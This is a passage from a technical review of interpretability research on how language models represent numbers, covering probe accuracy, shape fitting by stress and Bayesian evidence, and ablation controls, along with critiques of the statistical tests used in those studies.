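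A second dimension could make the remainder readable again. If it contained m alone, subtracting 10 times that dimension from the first would leave 4r. Whether the remainder is readable in real embeddings therefore depends on whether there is a direction along which the class means differ by more than the members of each class do. The power spectrum can't be used to determine this, because it sums the power over all dimensions and doesn't show how much each one contributed.

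### Models with the same peaks

Fu and colleagues trained several networks, mostly with around 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. They then trained linear classifiers to predict remainders from the embeddings, and scored them by Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

This score is 0 for guessing and 1, or 100%, for a perfect classifier. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions for 1,000 numbers, so only scores on held-out numbers are informative. The scores below come from ten-fold cross-validation.

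For period 10, κ was 85 (87% accuracy) for a transformer and 78 (80% accuracy) for Gated DeltaNet, a recent type of recurrent network. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance even though it had more spectral power at period 10 than the transformer. Its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven scatter within the LSTM's classes, which was thousands of times greater in some directions than in others. Uneven scatter hides the remainder only if the class means differ mainly in the noisy directions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced the unevenness about eightfold and raised κ to 39 for period 10.

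The Fourier transform has the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 without any model, if we represent each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others. Suppose all numbers were equally common except multiples of 10, which were each twice as common. The spectrum would have clear peaks, but a probe could recognise only the remainder 0 and would have to guess among the other nine, so its accuracy would be 20%, or a κ of 11. With the real frequencies of numbers in the text, the probe was at chance.

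To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained further transformers on altered text or with limited context:

| Change | κ for period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| No number can interact with another | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, drawn by overall frequency | About 0 |

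All six models had nearly the same peaks. The data in the last row preserve only the frequencies of the numbers, which are enough to produce the peaks but not a readable remainder.

In existing language models, the remainders that match the peaks are readable. Across eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. A remainder can also be readable without a prominent peak. In Llama 3 8B, for example, κ was 99.8 for period 3, which is not among the usual peaks. Weak power at a period is enough to make the remainder readable if numbers with the same remainder vary little along the direction that separates the remainders.

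For period 7, κ in the same model was −10, worse than guessing. Smoothness may explain this. If a left-out number lies between its two neighbours, a classifier tends to choose one of their remainders, and both are wrong.

### A high correlation and a wrong number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained ridge probes to predict the logarithm of numbers with 2 to 10 digits from the activations of three models. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. To explain this, they considered whether the models might use a stronger nonlinear code or encode numbers imprecisely.

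A third possibility is that this probe needs more precision than one direction can provide. The nine lengths are equally common in their data, so the base-2 logarithms have a variance of roughly 74. The probe would need an R² of about 0.999997 to achieve a typical error of 1% in the number. For the plain numbers 0 to 999, only about 4% of predictions would round to the right number even with an R² of 0.999.

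Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested whether other probes would do better. They used the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and compared four probes:

| Probe | How it predicts the number |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rounds a·x + b |
| Logarithmic | Rounds exp(a·x + b) − 1 |
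| Binary | Scores every number by its binary digits and picks the highest |
| Sinusoidal | Scores every number by a fixed list of sines and cosines and picks the highest |

The last two probes calculate the score of a candidate k as

score(k) = (W_out s(k))·(W_in x),

where s(k) is the fixed description of k in binary digits or waves. Training determines only the two matrices. W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 coordinates, and W_out converts the description into a template with the same 100 coordinates.

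Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe that had not been trained on it. Each probe had to choose among all 1,000 numbers. The sinusoidal probe was the best overall and almost perfect for most models. In Llama 3 1B it missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999.

### What the built-in waves contribute

The waves supply weights even for numbers absent from training. Suppose a probe has recovered the position of 437 on three circles of radius 1, with periods 10, 100 and 1,000. The score of a candidate k is the sum of cos(2π(437 − k)/T) over the three periods T. The correct answer, 437, scores 3, while 438, 447 and 537 each score about 2.81. With the circle of period 1,000 alone, 437 would score 1 and 438 would score 0.99998, so even slight noise could make 438 score higher.

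Kadlčík and colleagues ran their probes on two controls, random Gaussian vectors and the real embeddings in shuffled order. Accuracy was zero on both, while guessing would give about one correct answer in a thousand.

These failures make the success on real embeddings much more informative than a fitted R². For an embedding with 2,048 dimensions, W_in alone has 204,800 weights, but there are at most 950 training numbers, so a high score on those numbers would be no evidence about the embeddings. But the probe cannot identify an unseen number from noise. It can do so from real embeddings only if they relate to the values in a way that holds across numbers and the waves can express that relation.

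The controls don't establish that the relation is periodic, because they also remove the similarity between neighbouring numbers. A random walk would be a stricter control. The sinusoidal probe's advantage over the binary probe is also hard to interpret, because numbers below 1,000 have only ten binary digits, which gives the binary probe far fewer functions to use.

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B shows little of the wave pattern in its number embeddings, and the sinusoidal probe does poorly on them. Yet the model makes errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so it must distinguish the numbers in some other way. The sinusoidal probe's failure therefore doesn't show that OLMo 2 32B lacks precise numbers, just as the failure of other probes didn't show this for the other models.

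Štefánik and colleagues let a later version of the probe learn the frequency, phase and amplitude of each wave. They tested it on the days of the week and the months, leaving one out at a time. In all six models, it identified six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months, always missing Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so they suspect that the probe cannot handle whichever item comes first.

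They also compared the sinusoidal probe with TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into predicted tokens. For numbers that span several tokens, the probe recovered the preceding part of the number from the last token with 99% accuracy, while TunedLens did so at most about half the time.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the errors that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A noisy estimate of the total would more often miss by 1 or 2. They therefore trained a separate circular probe for each digit, on activations for 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. They repeated this for several number bases and counted a prediction as correct only if every digit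 was right:

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 (one circle for the whole number) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores are averages over all but the first few layers. They understate how well the probes read individual digits in small bases, where numbers have more digits. A number below 2,000 has up to eleven binary digits, so if errors in different digits were independent, the base 2 score of 0.16 would mean about 85% accuracy per digit. The base 10 score of 0.91 would mean about 98% for each of four digits.

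Testing other bases controls for smoothness better than using random vectors. On a random walk, a circular probe would place most left-out numbers midway between their neighbours, so it would read the last digit correctly in bases 7, 9 and 11 as well as in base 10. The low scores in those bases count against smoothness as the explanation. Tokenization is not the whole explanation either, because Mistral 7B receives each digit as a separate token, while Llama 3 8B has one token for each number below 1,000.

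The Llama probes also partly worked on number words, which they had not been trained on. At the best layer, they correctly read 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty". When Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, the model's output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a linear intervention.

These results are good evidence that decimal digits are readable, but weaker evidence that they lie on circles. Ten unrelated clusters could pass the same test, as with the circular probe of Fu and colleagues. One could check this by retraining the probes with the digits placed on the circle in a scrambled order, using the same order for all numbers. If the probes did equally well, their accuracy would not support the circular order. Levy and Geva allow that models may hold several redundant representations of a number.

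A plain table of digits might decode the embeddings just as well as the sinusoidal probe, which leaves a similar question open. The table has one yes-or-no function for each digit in each place, or 30 for the numbers 0 to 999. It also supplies a template for an unseen number such as 437, because its digits occur in the same places in other numbers. With equal weights, this template would give 437 a score of 3 and any other number at most 2.

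The two descriptions overlap, because the waves of periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 can together express any function of the last digit. A sinusoidal probe with all these waves could therefore read ten clusters in any arrangement. Allowing only the wave of period 10 for the last digit would be a stricter test, because the probe could then succeed only if some plane of the embeddings had the ten digits roughly in order around a circle. In a space with enough dimensions to separate all ten clusters, even that test would need the scrambled order as a control.

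## Comparing candidate shapes by stress and by Bayesian evidence

You can decode the same numbers using either a table of digits or a list of waves, so a good score for one description doesn't rule out the other. Two recent methods fit several candidate shapes to the same activations and rank the shapes. One measures how much the distances between points differ from the ideal distances for each shape. The other calculates how probable the activations are under each shape.

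### From ideal distances to stress

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each hypothesis by how far apart any two values should be. For a circle of radius 1, this is the length of the chord between two points. If the values run from 0 to 1 over one full turn, the distance is

d(v, v′) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |v − v′|.

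Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) then looks for a linear map W from the activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances. The map should minimise

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)²)²,

summed over all pairs of inputs. Minimising this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate the solution:

1. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates for every value. For the circle, these are the usual cosine and sine.
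2. A ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 predicts these coordinates from the activations.
3. The stress S measures the mismatch on held-out activations:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(vᵢ, vⱼ))² / Σ d(vᵢ, vⱼ)².

For example, the four seasons are a quarter turn apart, so neighbours should be 1.41 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. If the map puts spring, summer and autumn in the right places but winter only halfway from the centre to its place, winter is 1.12 from spring and autumn, and 1.5 from summer. The squared errors add up to 0.43 and the squared ideal distances to 16, so S is 0.027.

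If we shrink this picture to half its size, its shape stays the same but S rises to 0.31. This also affects comparisons between methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) show that they could produce all six possible rankings of three drawings of one dataset by resizing them, and some of those rankings put a random drawing first. To fix this, they rescale each drawing to the size that gives the lowest stress before comparing them. The problem is milder in SMDS, because the regression is fitted to match the ideal size. But regressions pull uncertain predictions towards the mean, so a noisy shape can also get a poor score for being too small.

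### Seven candidates

Tiblias and colleagues tested SMDS on short prompts about time. One prompt says on which dates three people took a bus and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". The value is the date that belongs to the correct answer. They used up to 500 correctly answered prompts for each model and task, and compared seven shapes. These are the scores of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on two tasks, given as −ln S, so higher is better:

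| Shape | Ideal distance between two values | Dates | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | Difference between their logarithms | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 2.15 | 0.96 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | The same, with logarithms | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| Circle | Chord, as above | 2.27 | 1.21 |
| Discrete circle | Steps along the shorter way round | 2.21 | 1.14 |
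| Clusters | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Tiblias and colleagues warn that scores often lie close together, as those of the circle and discrete circle do here. They therefore repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times and applied two rank tests. A Friedman test ranks the seven shapes on each split and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A Nemenyi test then shows which pairs of shapes differ. For most tasks, the leading shape was not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth.

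They then drew 500 bootstrap samples of the prompts and tested each fit on the prompts left out of its sample. Every task had a clear leader except one that only distinguished warm months from cold ones, because nearly all the shapes predict the same single distance between two labels. The circle led for dates, and the logarithmic line led for durations and for how often an event recurs. The researchers caution that the durations and frequencies in their prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may have produced the logarithmic result.

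The bootstrap reuses the same 500 prompts, so the extra certainty doesn't come from new data. With 50 scores for each of seven shapes, the Nemenyi test requires average ranks to differ by 1.27 at the 0.05 level, but a difference of 0.40 is enough with 500 scores. More resampling can therefore make almost any stable difference significant, including one that arises from the scoring method.

### Stress on shuffled labels

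SMDS is a decoding regression, and Tiblias and colleagues note that its second step has the same form as a linear probe. With more than 2,000 dimensions and at most 500 prompts, only the held-out stress is informative. They split the data by prompt rather than by value, so if 500 prompts cover the 365 dates evenly, about 70% of the test dates also occur in the training data.

In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. For the four seasons, the cluster shape's score in Llama 3.2 3B fell from about 5.5 to 1.0. They must have shuffled the labels of individual prompts, because swapping whole seasons would leave four equally distant clusters and the same score. As with other shuffles of individual labels, the drop shows only that the activations carry information about the season.

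The shuffled scores are useful for another reason, because they differ from shape to shape. The circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on shuffled labels and the logarithmic line between 0.24 and 0.52. One can calculate roughly what to expect. Suppose the map sends the held-out activations to a random cloud of points unrelated to their labels:

1. Let D be the distance between two points in the cloud and d the ideal distance. If we rescale the cloud by a factor a, the average squared error is a²·mean(D²) − 2a·mean(D)·mean(d) + mean(d²).
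2. The best factor is a = mean(D)·mean(d)/mean(D²).
3. Substituting it gives S = 1 − [mean(D)²/mean(D²)] × [mean(d)²/mean(d²)].

For a circle and a bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, the brackets are 0.785 and 0.811, so S is 0.36 and the score is 1.01. For a line with evenly spread values, they are 0.637 and 0.667, and the score is 0.55. A circle beats a line by 0.46 on random points, because the distances on a circle vary less and are easier to match by accident. Subtracting these baselines from the scores of Llama 3.2 3B changes the ranking:

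| Shape | Score of a random cloud | Dates, above the cloud | Times of day, above the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Semicircle | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| Circle | 1.01 | 1.26 | 0.20 |

For times of day, the circle led in the original scores, but nearly all of its lead over the line comes from the baseline. This fits with the researchers' report that they could find no organised shape for this task at the end of the prompt. For dates, the three adjusted scores are close, and the circle no longer leads. That doesn't mean the dates form a semicircle, since subtraction is only one way to correct for the baseline. A more direct check would be to measure whether the centroids for late December and early January are as close in the full space as those for other neighbouring weeks.

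The result for durations is less vulnerable. The logarithmic line leads the next shape by 0.60 in the same model, although lines have a low baseline. Tiblias and colleagues also found that a sphere fits city locations better than three alternatives, with a lead of 0.16 to 0.18 over the runner-up. Random points would score about 1.4 on an evenly covered sphere, so this comparison also needs its own baseline.

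### Why evidence penalises unused flexibility

A Bayesian comparison uses each candidate's evidence, which is the probability the candidate gave the data before anyone fitted its weights. The ratio of two candidates' evidence is the Bayes factor, and its natural logarithm, measured in nats, is the evidence gap. A gap of 5 nats is a Bayes factor of e⁵, or about 150.

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, explains why a flexible model doesn't win automatically:

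1. Each model assigns probabilities to all possible data sets, and these add up to one. A model that can produce many different data sets must give each of them a smaller share.
2. The evidence averages the fit over all the weights that the model considered plausible beforehand, including the many that fit badly.
3. When the data pin the weights down, the evidence is approximately the probability of the data at the best weights, multiplied by an "Occam factor". For one weight, this factor is the range that still fits the data divided by the range that was plausible beforehand.

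Suppose a weight could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and the data narrow it to a range of width 0.2. The Occam factor is 0.2/20, or 1/100, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6 nats. Adding the weight is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable.

The size of the penalty depends on the prior, the distribution of plausible weights before seeing the data. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, demonstrate this by fitting sums of sines and cosines to 24 noisy points from a step function. When their prior allowed equally large weights at every frequency, the evidence peaked at about six harmonics and then fell. When it favoured smaller weights at higher frequencies, the evidence levelled off, because extra harmonics are penalised only to the extent that the prior allows them large weights.

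### The shape stage of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues apply this method to activations at the equals sign of addition and multiplication problems. They first reduce the activations to the directions along which the centroids vary more than chance, with a median of nine. They then model the coordinates zₙ of problem n, whose quantity has the value vₙ, as

zₙ = Wᵀφ(vₙ) + noise.

This is an encoding regression in which every weight has a Gaussian prior with variance α. The noise is also Gaussian and independent across problems, and its variance can differ between values. Because the model is linear and both distributions are Gaussian, we can average over the weights exactly. Each coordinate then follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance αΦΦᵀ + D, where each row of Φ contains the shape's functions evaluated at one problem and D contains the noise variances. The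 log evidence is the sum of the coordinates' log probabilities.

They compare six named shapes with a cubic polynomial as the baseline. Here s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period. A cell is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing:

| Candidate | Functions besides the constant | Number of functions | Cells with the highest evidence |
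|---|---|---|---|
| Line | s | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 2 | 4 |
| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 3 | 2 |
| Concentric | A circle with a fixed drift in radius | 3 | 0 |
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 3 | 13 |
| Torus | Two sine and cosine pairs | 4 | 230 |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s·cos ωv, s·sin ωv | 5 | 1,208 |

The last two functions of the ribbon let the radius of a helix grow or shrink with the value. The periods come from a Fourier analysis of the centroids. If the analysis gives a period T, the candidates may use T, 2T, 3T or T/2, and the evidence averages over these options.

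Kumar and colleagues select the best named shape if its evidence exceeds that of the cubic by at least 5 nats, or 10 nats when six or fewer values remain. The fitted position also has to correlate with the value at 0.5 or more. The strictest grade adds several conditions:

- The shape's error on held-out problems must be no more than 10% above that of the best alternative.
- It must have the highest evidence for all nine combinations of three random seeds and three prior variances (0.1, 1 and 10).
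- Its evidence gap and correlation, combined into one score, must stand out from 10,000 permutations of the values, after a correction for testing many cells.
- To name an exact shape instead of a family of similar shapes, it must also lead the runner-up by the same 5 or 10 nats, after an allowance for uncertainty about the period.

Of the 1,457 cells in which they could fit the shapes, 338 met all these conditions, and each was a ribbon or a torus.

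### Thousands of problems, few values

The two shapes with the most functions ranked first in 98.7% of the cells. The extra functions may describe real structure, but the Occam factor could also penalize them too little.

Consider one extra function, scaled to have an average square of 1 and uncorrelated with the others. If its fitted weight is w, the noise has variance σ² and there are N problems, it changes the log evidence of each coordinate by approximately

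Nw²/(2σ²) − ½ ln(1 + Nα/σ²).

The first term, the improvement in fit, grows in proportion to N, while the second, the penalty, grows only with the logarithm of N. With enough problems, the first term exceeds the second for any nonzero weight.

The formula treats every problem as new evidence about the shape, but 10,000 problems about ten digits still give only ten centroids. The model also assumes that the true centroids lie exactly on the shape, so any deviation too large to be noise favours a shape flexible enough to fit it.

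A more cautious model would allow each centroid a small random departure of its own. The table compares the two for ten digits and nine coordinates, with σ² = α = 1 and a weight of 0.1, so the extra function explains about 1% of the variance. In the last column, each centroid may also depart from the shape with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Problems | Change in log evidence, centroids exactly on the shape | Change in log evidence, centroids may depart from it |
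|---|---|---|
| 100 | −16 | −16 |
| 1,000 | 14 | −6 |
| 10,000 | 409 | 10 |

In the second model, the change never exceeds 14 nats, however many problems one adds.

GPT-J answered 8,415 of the addition problems correctly, and with that many, one extra function passes the 5-nat threshold at a weight of about 0.035, which explains roughly 0.1% of the variance. Among the study's twelve core quantities, the median gap for comparisons that identified an exact shape was 10,866 nats. Kumar and colleagues note that the gap depends on the numbers of problems and coordinates, and they compare gaps only within a cell. They describe the 5-nat threshold as necessary but not decisive.

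The gap of 10,866 nats measures the advantage over the cubic, not over the next-best shape, so it doesn't necessarily result from a tiny departure. Spread over 8,415 problems and nine coordinates, it is 0.14 nats per coordinate of each problem. This corresponds to predictions closer to the centroids by about half the spread of individual problems. The choice between a ribbon and an open helix can depend on much smaller differences.

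A large gap also doesn't mean the points follow the shape closely. For the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J, the ribbon led the cubic by 29,580 nats at one layer, but the correlation between the value and the fitted position was only 0.65.

### Clusters and random walks that look like ribbons

The ribbon can win this comparison even on activations that contain no ribbon. Suppose the ten digits form ten clusters, all equally far apart, so no order of the digits is special. Any five functions then explain exactly 5/9 of the variance between centroids, and any three explain 3/9. If the centroids vary as much as individual problems do in each of nine coordinates, then with 8,415 problems the ribbon leads the cubic by about 8,300 nats, close to the reported median, and the torus by about 4,200.

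Such clusters would first have to yield a period, which they can do if the strongest frequencies of their two leading coordinates are the same or adjacent. With ten values there are only five frequencies, so this would happen about half the time by chance. The required correlation of 0.5 might exclude the clusters later, but the count of 1,208 ribbons includes every cell where the ribbon had the highest evidence, whether or not it met that requirement.

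The permutation control would also catch equally distant clusters if it shuffles whole values, because every order of those clusters gives the same evidence. It would not catch them if it shuffles individual problems, and "permutations of the values" could describe either procedure. The held-out condition is a weaker test because it leaves out problems rather than values and keeps the directions, periods and noise estimates from the full data.

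For quantities that run from 0 to 99, smoothness is the bigger concern. On a random walk, both leading coordinates have their strongest frequency at one cycle over the range, so the candidate periods are 50, 100, 200 and 300. At a period of 200, the ribbon completes only half a turn, so it is just a flexible smooth curve. It would explain about 0.88 of the variance and the cubic 0.81, and with thousands of problems that difference can amount to hundreds of nats. A degree-five polynomial is a fairer baseline, since it has as many functions as the ribbon and would explain 0.87.

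### What the best shape means

The winning shape is the best description among the candidates, under one model of the noise and one prior. According to both studies, their methods test proposed shapes and don't discover new ones. The list of candidates can keep growing, and UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, the software for the SMDS paper, has since added shapes such as spirals, tori and Klein bottles.

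A model that gives every value its own free centroid would be a useful addition to Kumar and colleagues' list. For ten digits, this model requires four more functions than the ribbon, which would add a penalty of about 160 nats with 8,415 problems and nine coordinates. If the free centroids had higher evidence despite this penalty, the ribbon would summarize the arrangement without describing it completely. By the calculation above, that would happen if the ribbon missed the centroids by a total variance of only 4% of the noise variance in one coordinate.

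Such additions should have a limit. MacKay mentions the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred. Its evidence is enormous, but it deserves a tiny prior probability because an enormous number of equally specific hypotheses turned out wrong. He also cites a study of ancient stone circles, for which some people had proposed elaborate geometries. The study penalized each theory for the length of the computer program needed to decode the data. Evidence alone includes no such penalty for choosing an elaborate shape after looking at a plot.

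The choice of prior matters less when gaps are this large. A tenfold change in α alters the penalty by about 1.15 nats per weight in each coordinate. The ribbon has two more functions than the open helix, so over nine coordinates the difference between their penalties changes by about 21 nats. That could reverse a close comparison but not one decided by thousands of nats, so in cells with such gaps, repeating the analysis with three prior variances is an easy test to pass. A different noise model could change the result much more.

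A preference for the ribbon also doesn't contradict the number helix. The ribbon is an open helix when the weights on its last two functions are zero, so a preference for the ribbon means that a changing radius improves the description. Kumar and colleagues therefore present it as a refinement. Their open helix has only one period, and they did not include Kantamneni and Tegmark's generalised helix among the candidates. The two groups also mostly studied different tokens, the equals sign in one case and the first number in the other.

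The torus is also compatible with the earlier account. With periods 10 and 5, its functions are two of the pairs in the generalised helix, and the ten digits lie on a single closed loop that winds around the torus. This loop is a circle with its second harmonic. A test of the generalised helix against the ribbon would have to include both as candidates at the same token and count each number once instead of once per problem.

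## Whether the shape belongs to the quantity and whether the model uses it

A shape that passes every statistical control may still come from a quantity other than the one in its label, or have no effect on the output. Researchers check for the first problem by removing related quantities and refitting the shape, and for the second by changing the activations while the model runs.

### Shapes inherited from related quantities

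In the earlier example, 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the answer's last digit, 1. Suppose a model represents the product of the last digits but has no separate representation of the answer's last digit. The centroid for answers ending in 1 is then a weighted average of the centroids for the products 1, 21 and 81, and the centroids for the other last digits are similar averages. If these averages lie on a circle, the circle passes every test of fit, because the centroids do lie on it.

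Kumar and colleagues call such a shape inherited. They test for inheritance in four steps:

1. Before any experiment, list the related quantities. For the last digit of a product, these are the two factors, their last digits, the product of those digits and the carry.
2. For each related quantity, find the directions along which its centroids vary more than chance, and combine them all into one subspace.
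3. Delete that subspace from every activation.
4. Refit the selected shape with the same period and noise, and measure its lead over the cubic baseline again.

If g is the lead in log evidence before the removal and g⊥ the lead after it, the verdict depends on

Δ = g − g⊥.

When Δ is negative, the lead has grown, and Kumar and colleagues call the shape owned. Otherwise they call it inherited. Of 1,330 cells, 253 were owned and 1,077 (81%) inherited:

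| Kind of quantity | Cells | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum and difference of the two numbers | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Column sums with the incoming carry | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the two numbers | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums without the carry | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| The two numbers themselves | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Products of two digits | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of the two numbers | 10 | 3 | 0 |
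| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

The ribbon for the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J's additions at layer 20 is one example of a shape that belongs to its quantity. Deleting the directions of the two tens digits removed 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-J has a code for this sum that the two digits don't account for.

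### Limits of the removal rule

Kumar and colleagues note that the removal can delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, which produces a false "inherited" verdict. They also note that a related quantity missing from the list can produce a false "owned" verdict.

The first limit makes an inherited verdict almost certain for some quantities. Suppose a model kept a circle for the last digit of the answer in a separate plane. The products 1, 21 and 81 would share one point in that plane, and 2, 12, 32, 42 and 72 would share another. The plane would therefore also help to separate the products, so removing the products would delete the plane too. The last digit was inherited in all 30 of its cells with a verdict, as Kumar and colleagues expected from the arithmetic, but we can't tell from this result whether the models have such a plane.

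The second limit may affect the sum of the tens digits. After the removal, its 19 centroids for the values 0 to 18 make about two turns. The tens digit of the answer would produce the same pattern, because it repeats whenever the sum of the tens digits rises by 10. That digit isn't on the list for this sum, which contains only the two digits being added. In general, the lists contain the inputs to each step of written arithmetic but not its results, so the finding that answer digits and carries never have a shape of their own may partly reflect the choice of lists.

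The rule can also count as inherited a shape that largely survives the removal of the related quantities. For example, a shape whose lead falls from 10,000 to 8,000 nats counts as inherited, although it still fits the remaining activations much better than the alternatives. The 81% figure is the share of shapes whose lead did not grow, and it may include some that survived largely intact.

### Ablating the shape's directions

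To test whether the output depends on a shape, Kumar and colleagues intervene on two subspaces at the equals sign. The probe subspace is the one in which they fitted the shapes, with a median of nine dimensions. The shape's subspace lies inside it and has at most five. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span either subspace, the two interventions on an activation h are

ablation: h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

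patching: h + PPᵀ(h′ − h).

Ablation replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with its average h̄. Patching replaces it with the corresponding part of h′, the activation for another problem.

Ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and ablating the shape's subspace lowered it by 7.7, or 61% as much. That percentage was 69% in GPT-J, 60% in Pythia and 42% in Llama. It also varied by layer: for the core quantities in Llama's additions, ablating the probe subspace at layer 28 lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while ablating the shape's subspace lowered it by 0.2.

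A comparison with random five-dimensional subspaces inside the probe subspace would make the 61% easier to interpret. If those kept a similar share of the effect, the shape's subspace would be no more special than a random one. Ablation also can't distinguish a ring from a set of clusters, because removing a plane that holds ten digits destroys the information about them whether they lie in order around a circle or in ten unrelated places.

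For the final verdict, ablating the shape has to change the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 logits more than ablating random subspaces does. About 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones met this condition, so ownership did not predict use. For example, the shape for the last digit of a product is inherited, but ablating it lowered the score by an average of 0.78 logits in GPT-J and 0.82 in Pythia.

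The 46 cells that passed all four tests cover only 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, because the same combination can pass with up to three kinds of preprocessing. Only five combinations passed with all three.

### Random subspaces as a control

Any change to an activation may disturb a model, and changing more dimensions usually disturbs it more. Researchers therefore often repeat an intervention on random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. If intervening on a random subspace has the same effect, the effect is not evidence that the model uses the shape.

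This control is easy to beat because a random k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional activations contains on average only k/d of the variance. Five random dimensions out of 4,096 contain about 0.12%, so ablating them changes almost nothing, whereas the directions of a fitted shape usually contain far more variance. Kumar and colleagues point out that their control matches the number of dimensions but not the variance. A stricter control would use directions unrelated to the quantity that contain as much variance as the shape, or make all the edits equally long.

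Random subspaces also fail to detect effects through a dormant direction, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. A dormant direction can change the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the quantity, but later layers don't use it. The second can change the output but is always zero. Two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

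- Replacing the second prompt's whole activation with the first one's gives (1, 0). The output doesn't change, because the coordinate that matters is still zero.
- Patching only along the diagonal between the two axes gives (0, 1). The output changes, although neither prompt ever used the second coordinate.

A random subspace is unlikely to combine two such directions, so the diagonal would look much better than the control. The remedy is to compare the patch's effect with that of replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire output of the same feed-forward network gave −8% on the same scale. It also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

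The problem is less likely when the directions come from centroids, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, because centroids don't differ along a dormant direction. It is more likely when researchers train a subspace to change the output, because training favors any subspace that produces the change, regardless of how it does so.

### The circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found their circles without fitting them to the calendar. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions into clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They then looked for clusters whose rebuilt activations no rotation could separate into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

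Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the cluster for weekdays ranked 9th on these criteria, the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. Engels and colleagues chose which principal components to plot, but they formed the clusters without using the labels, so a flexible fit cannot explain these circles.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. In each prompt, they took the activation at the day or month token, set its two circle coordinates to the ideal position of another day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as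 swapping in the entire activation from another prompt, and usually more than swapping in only the first five principal components.

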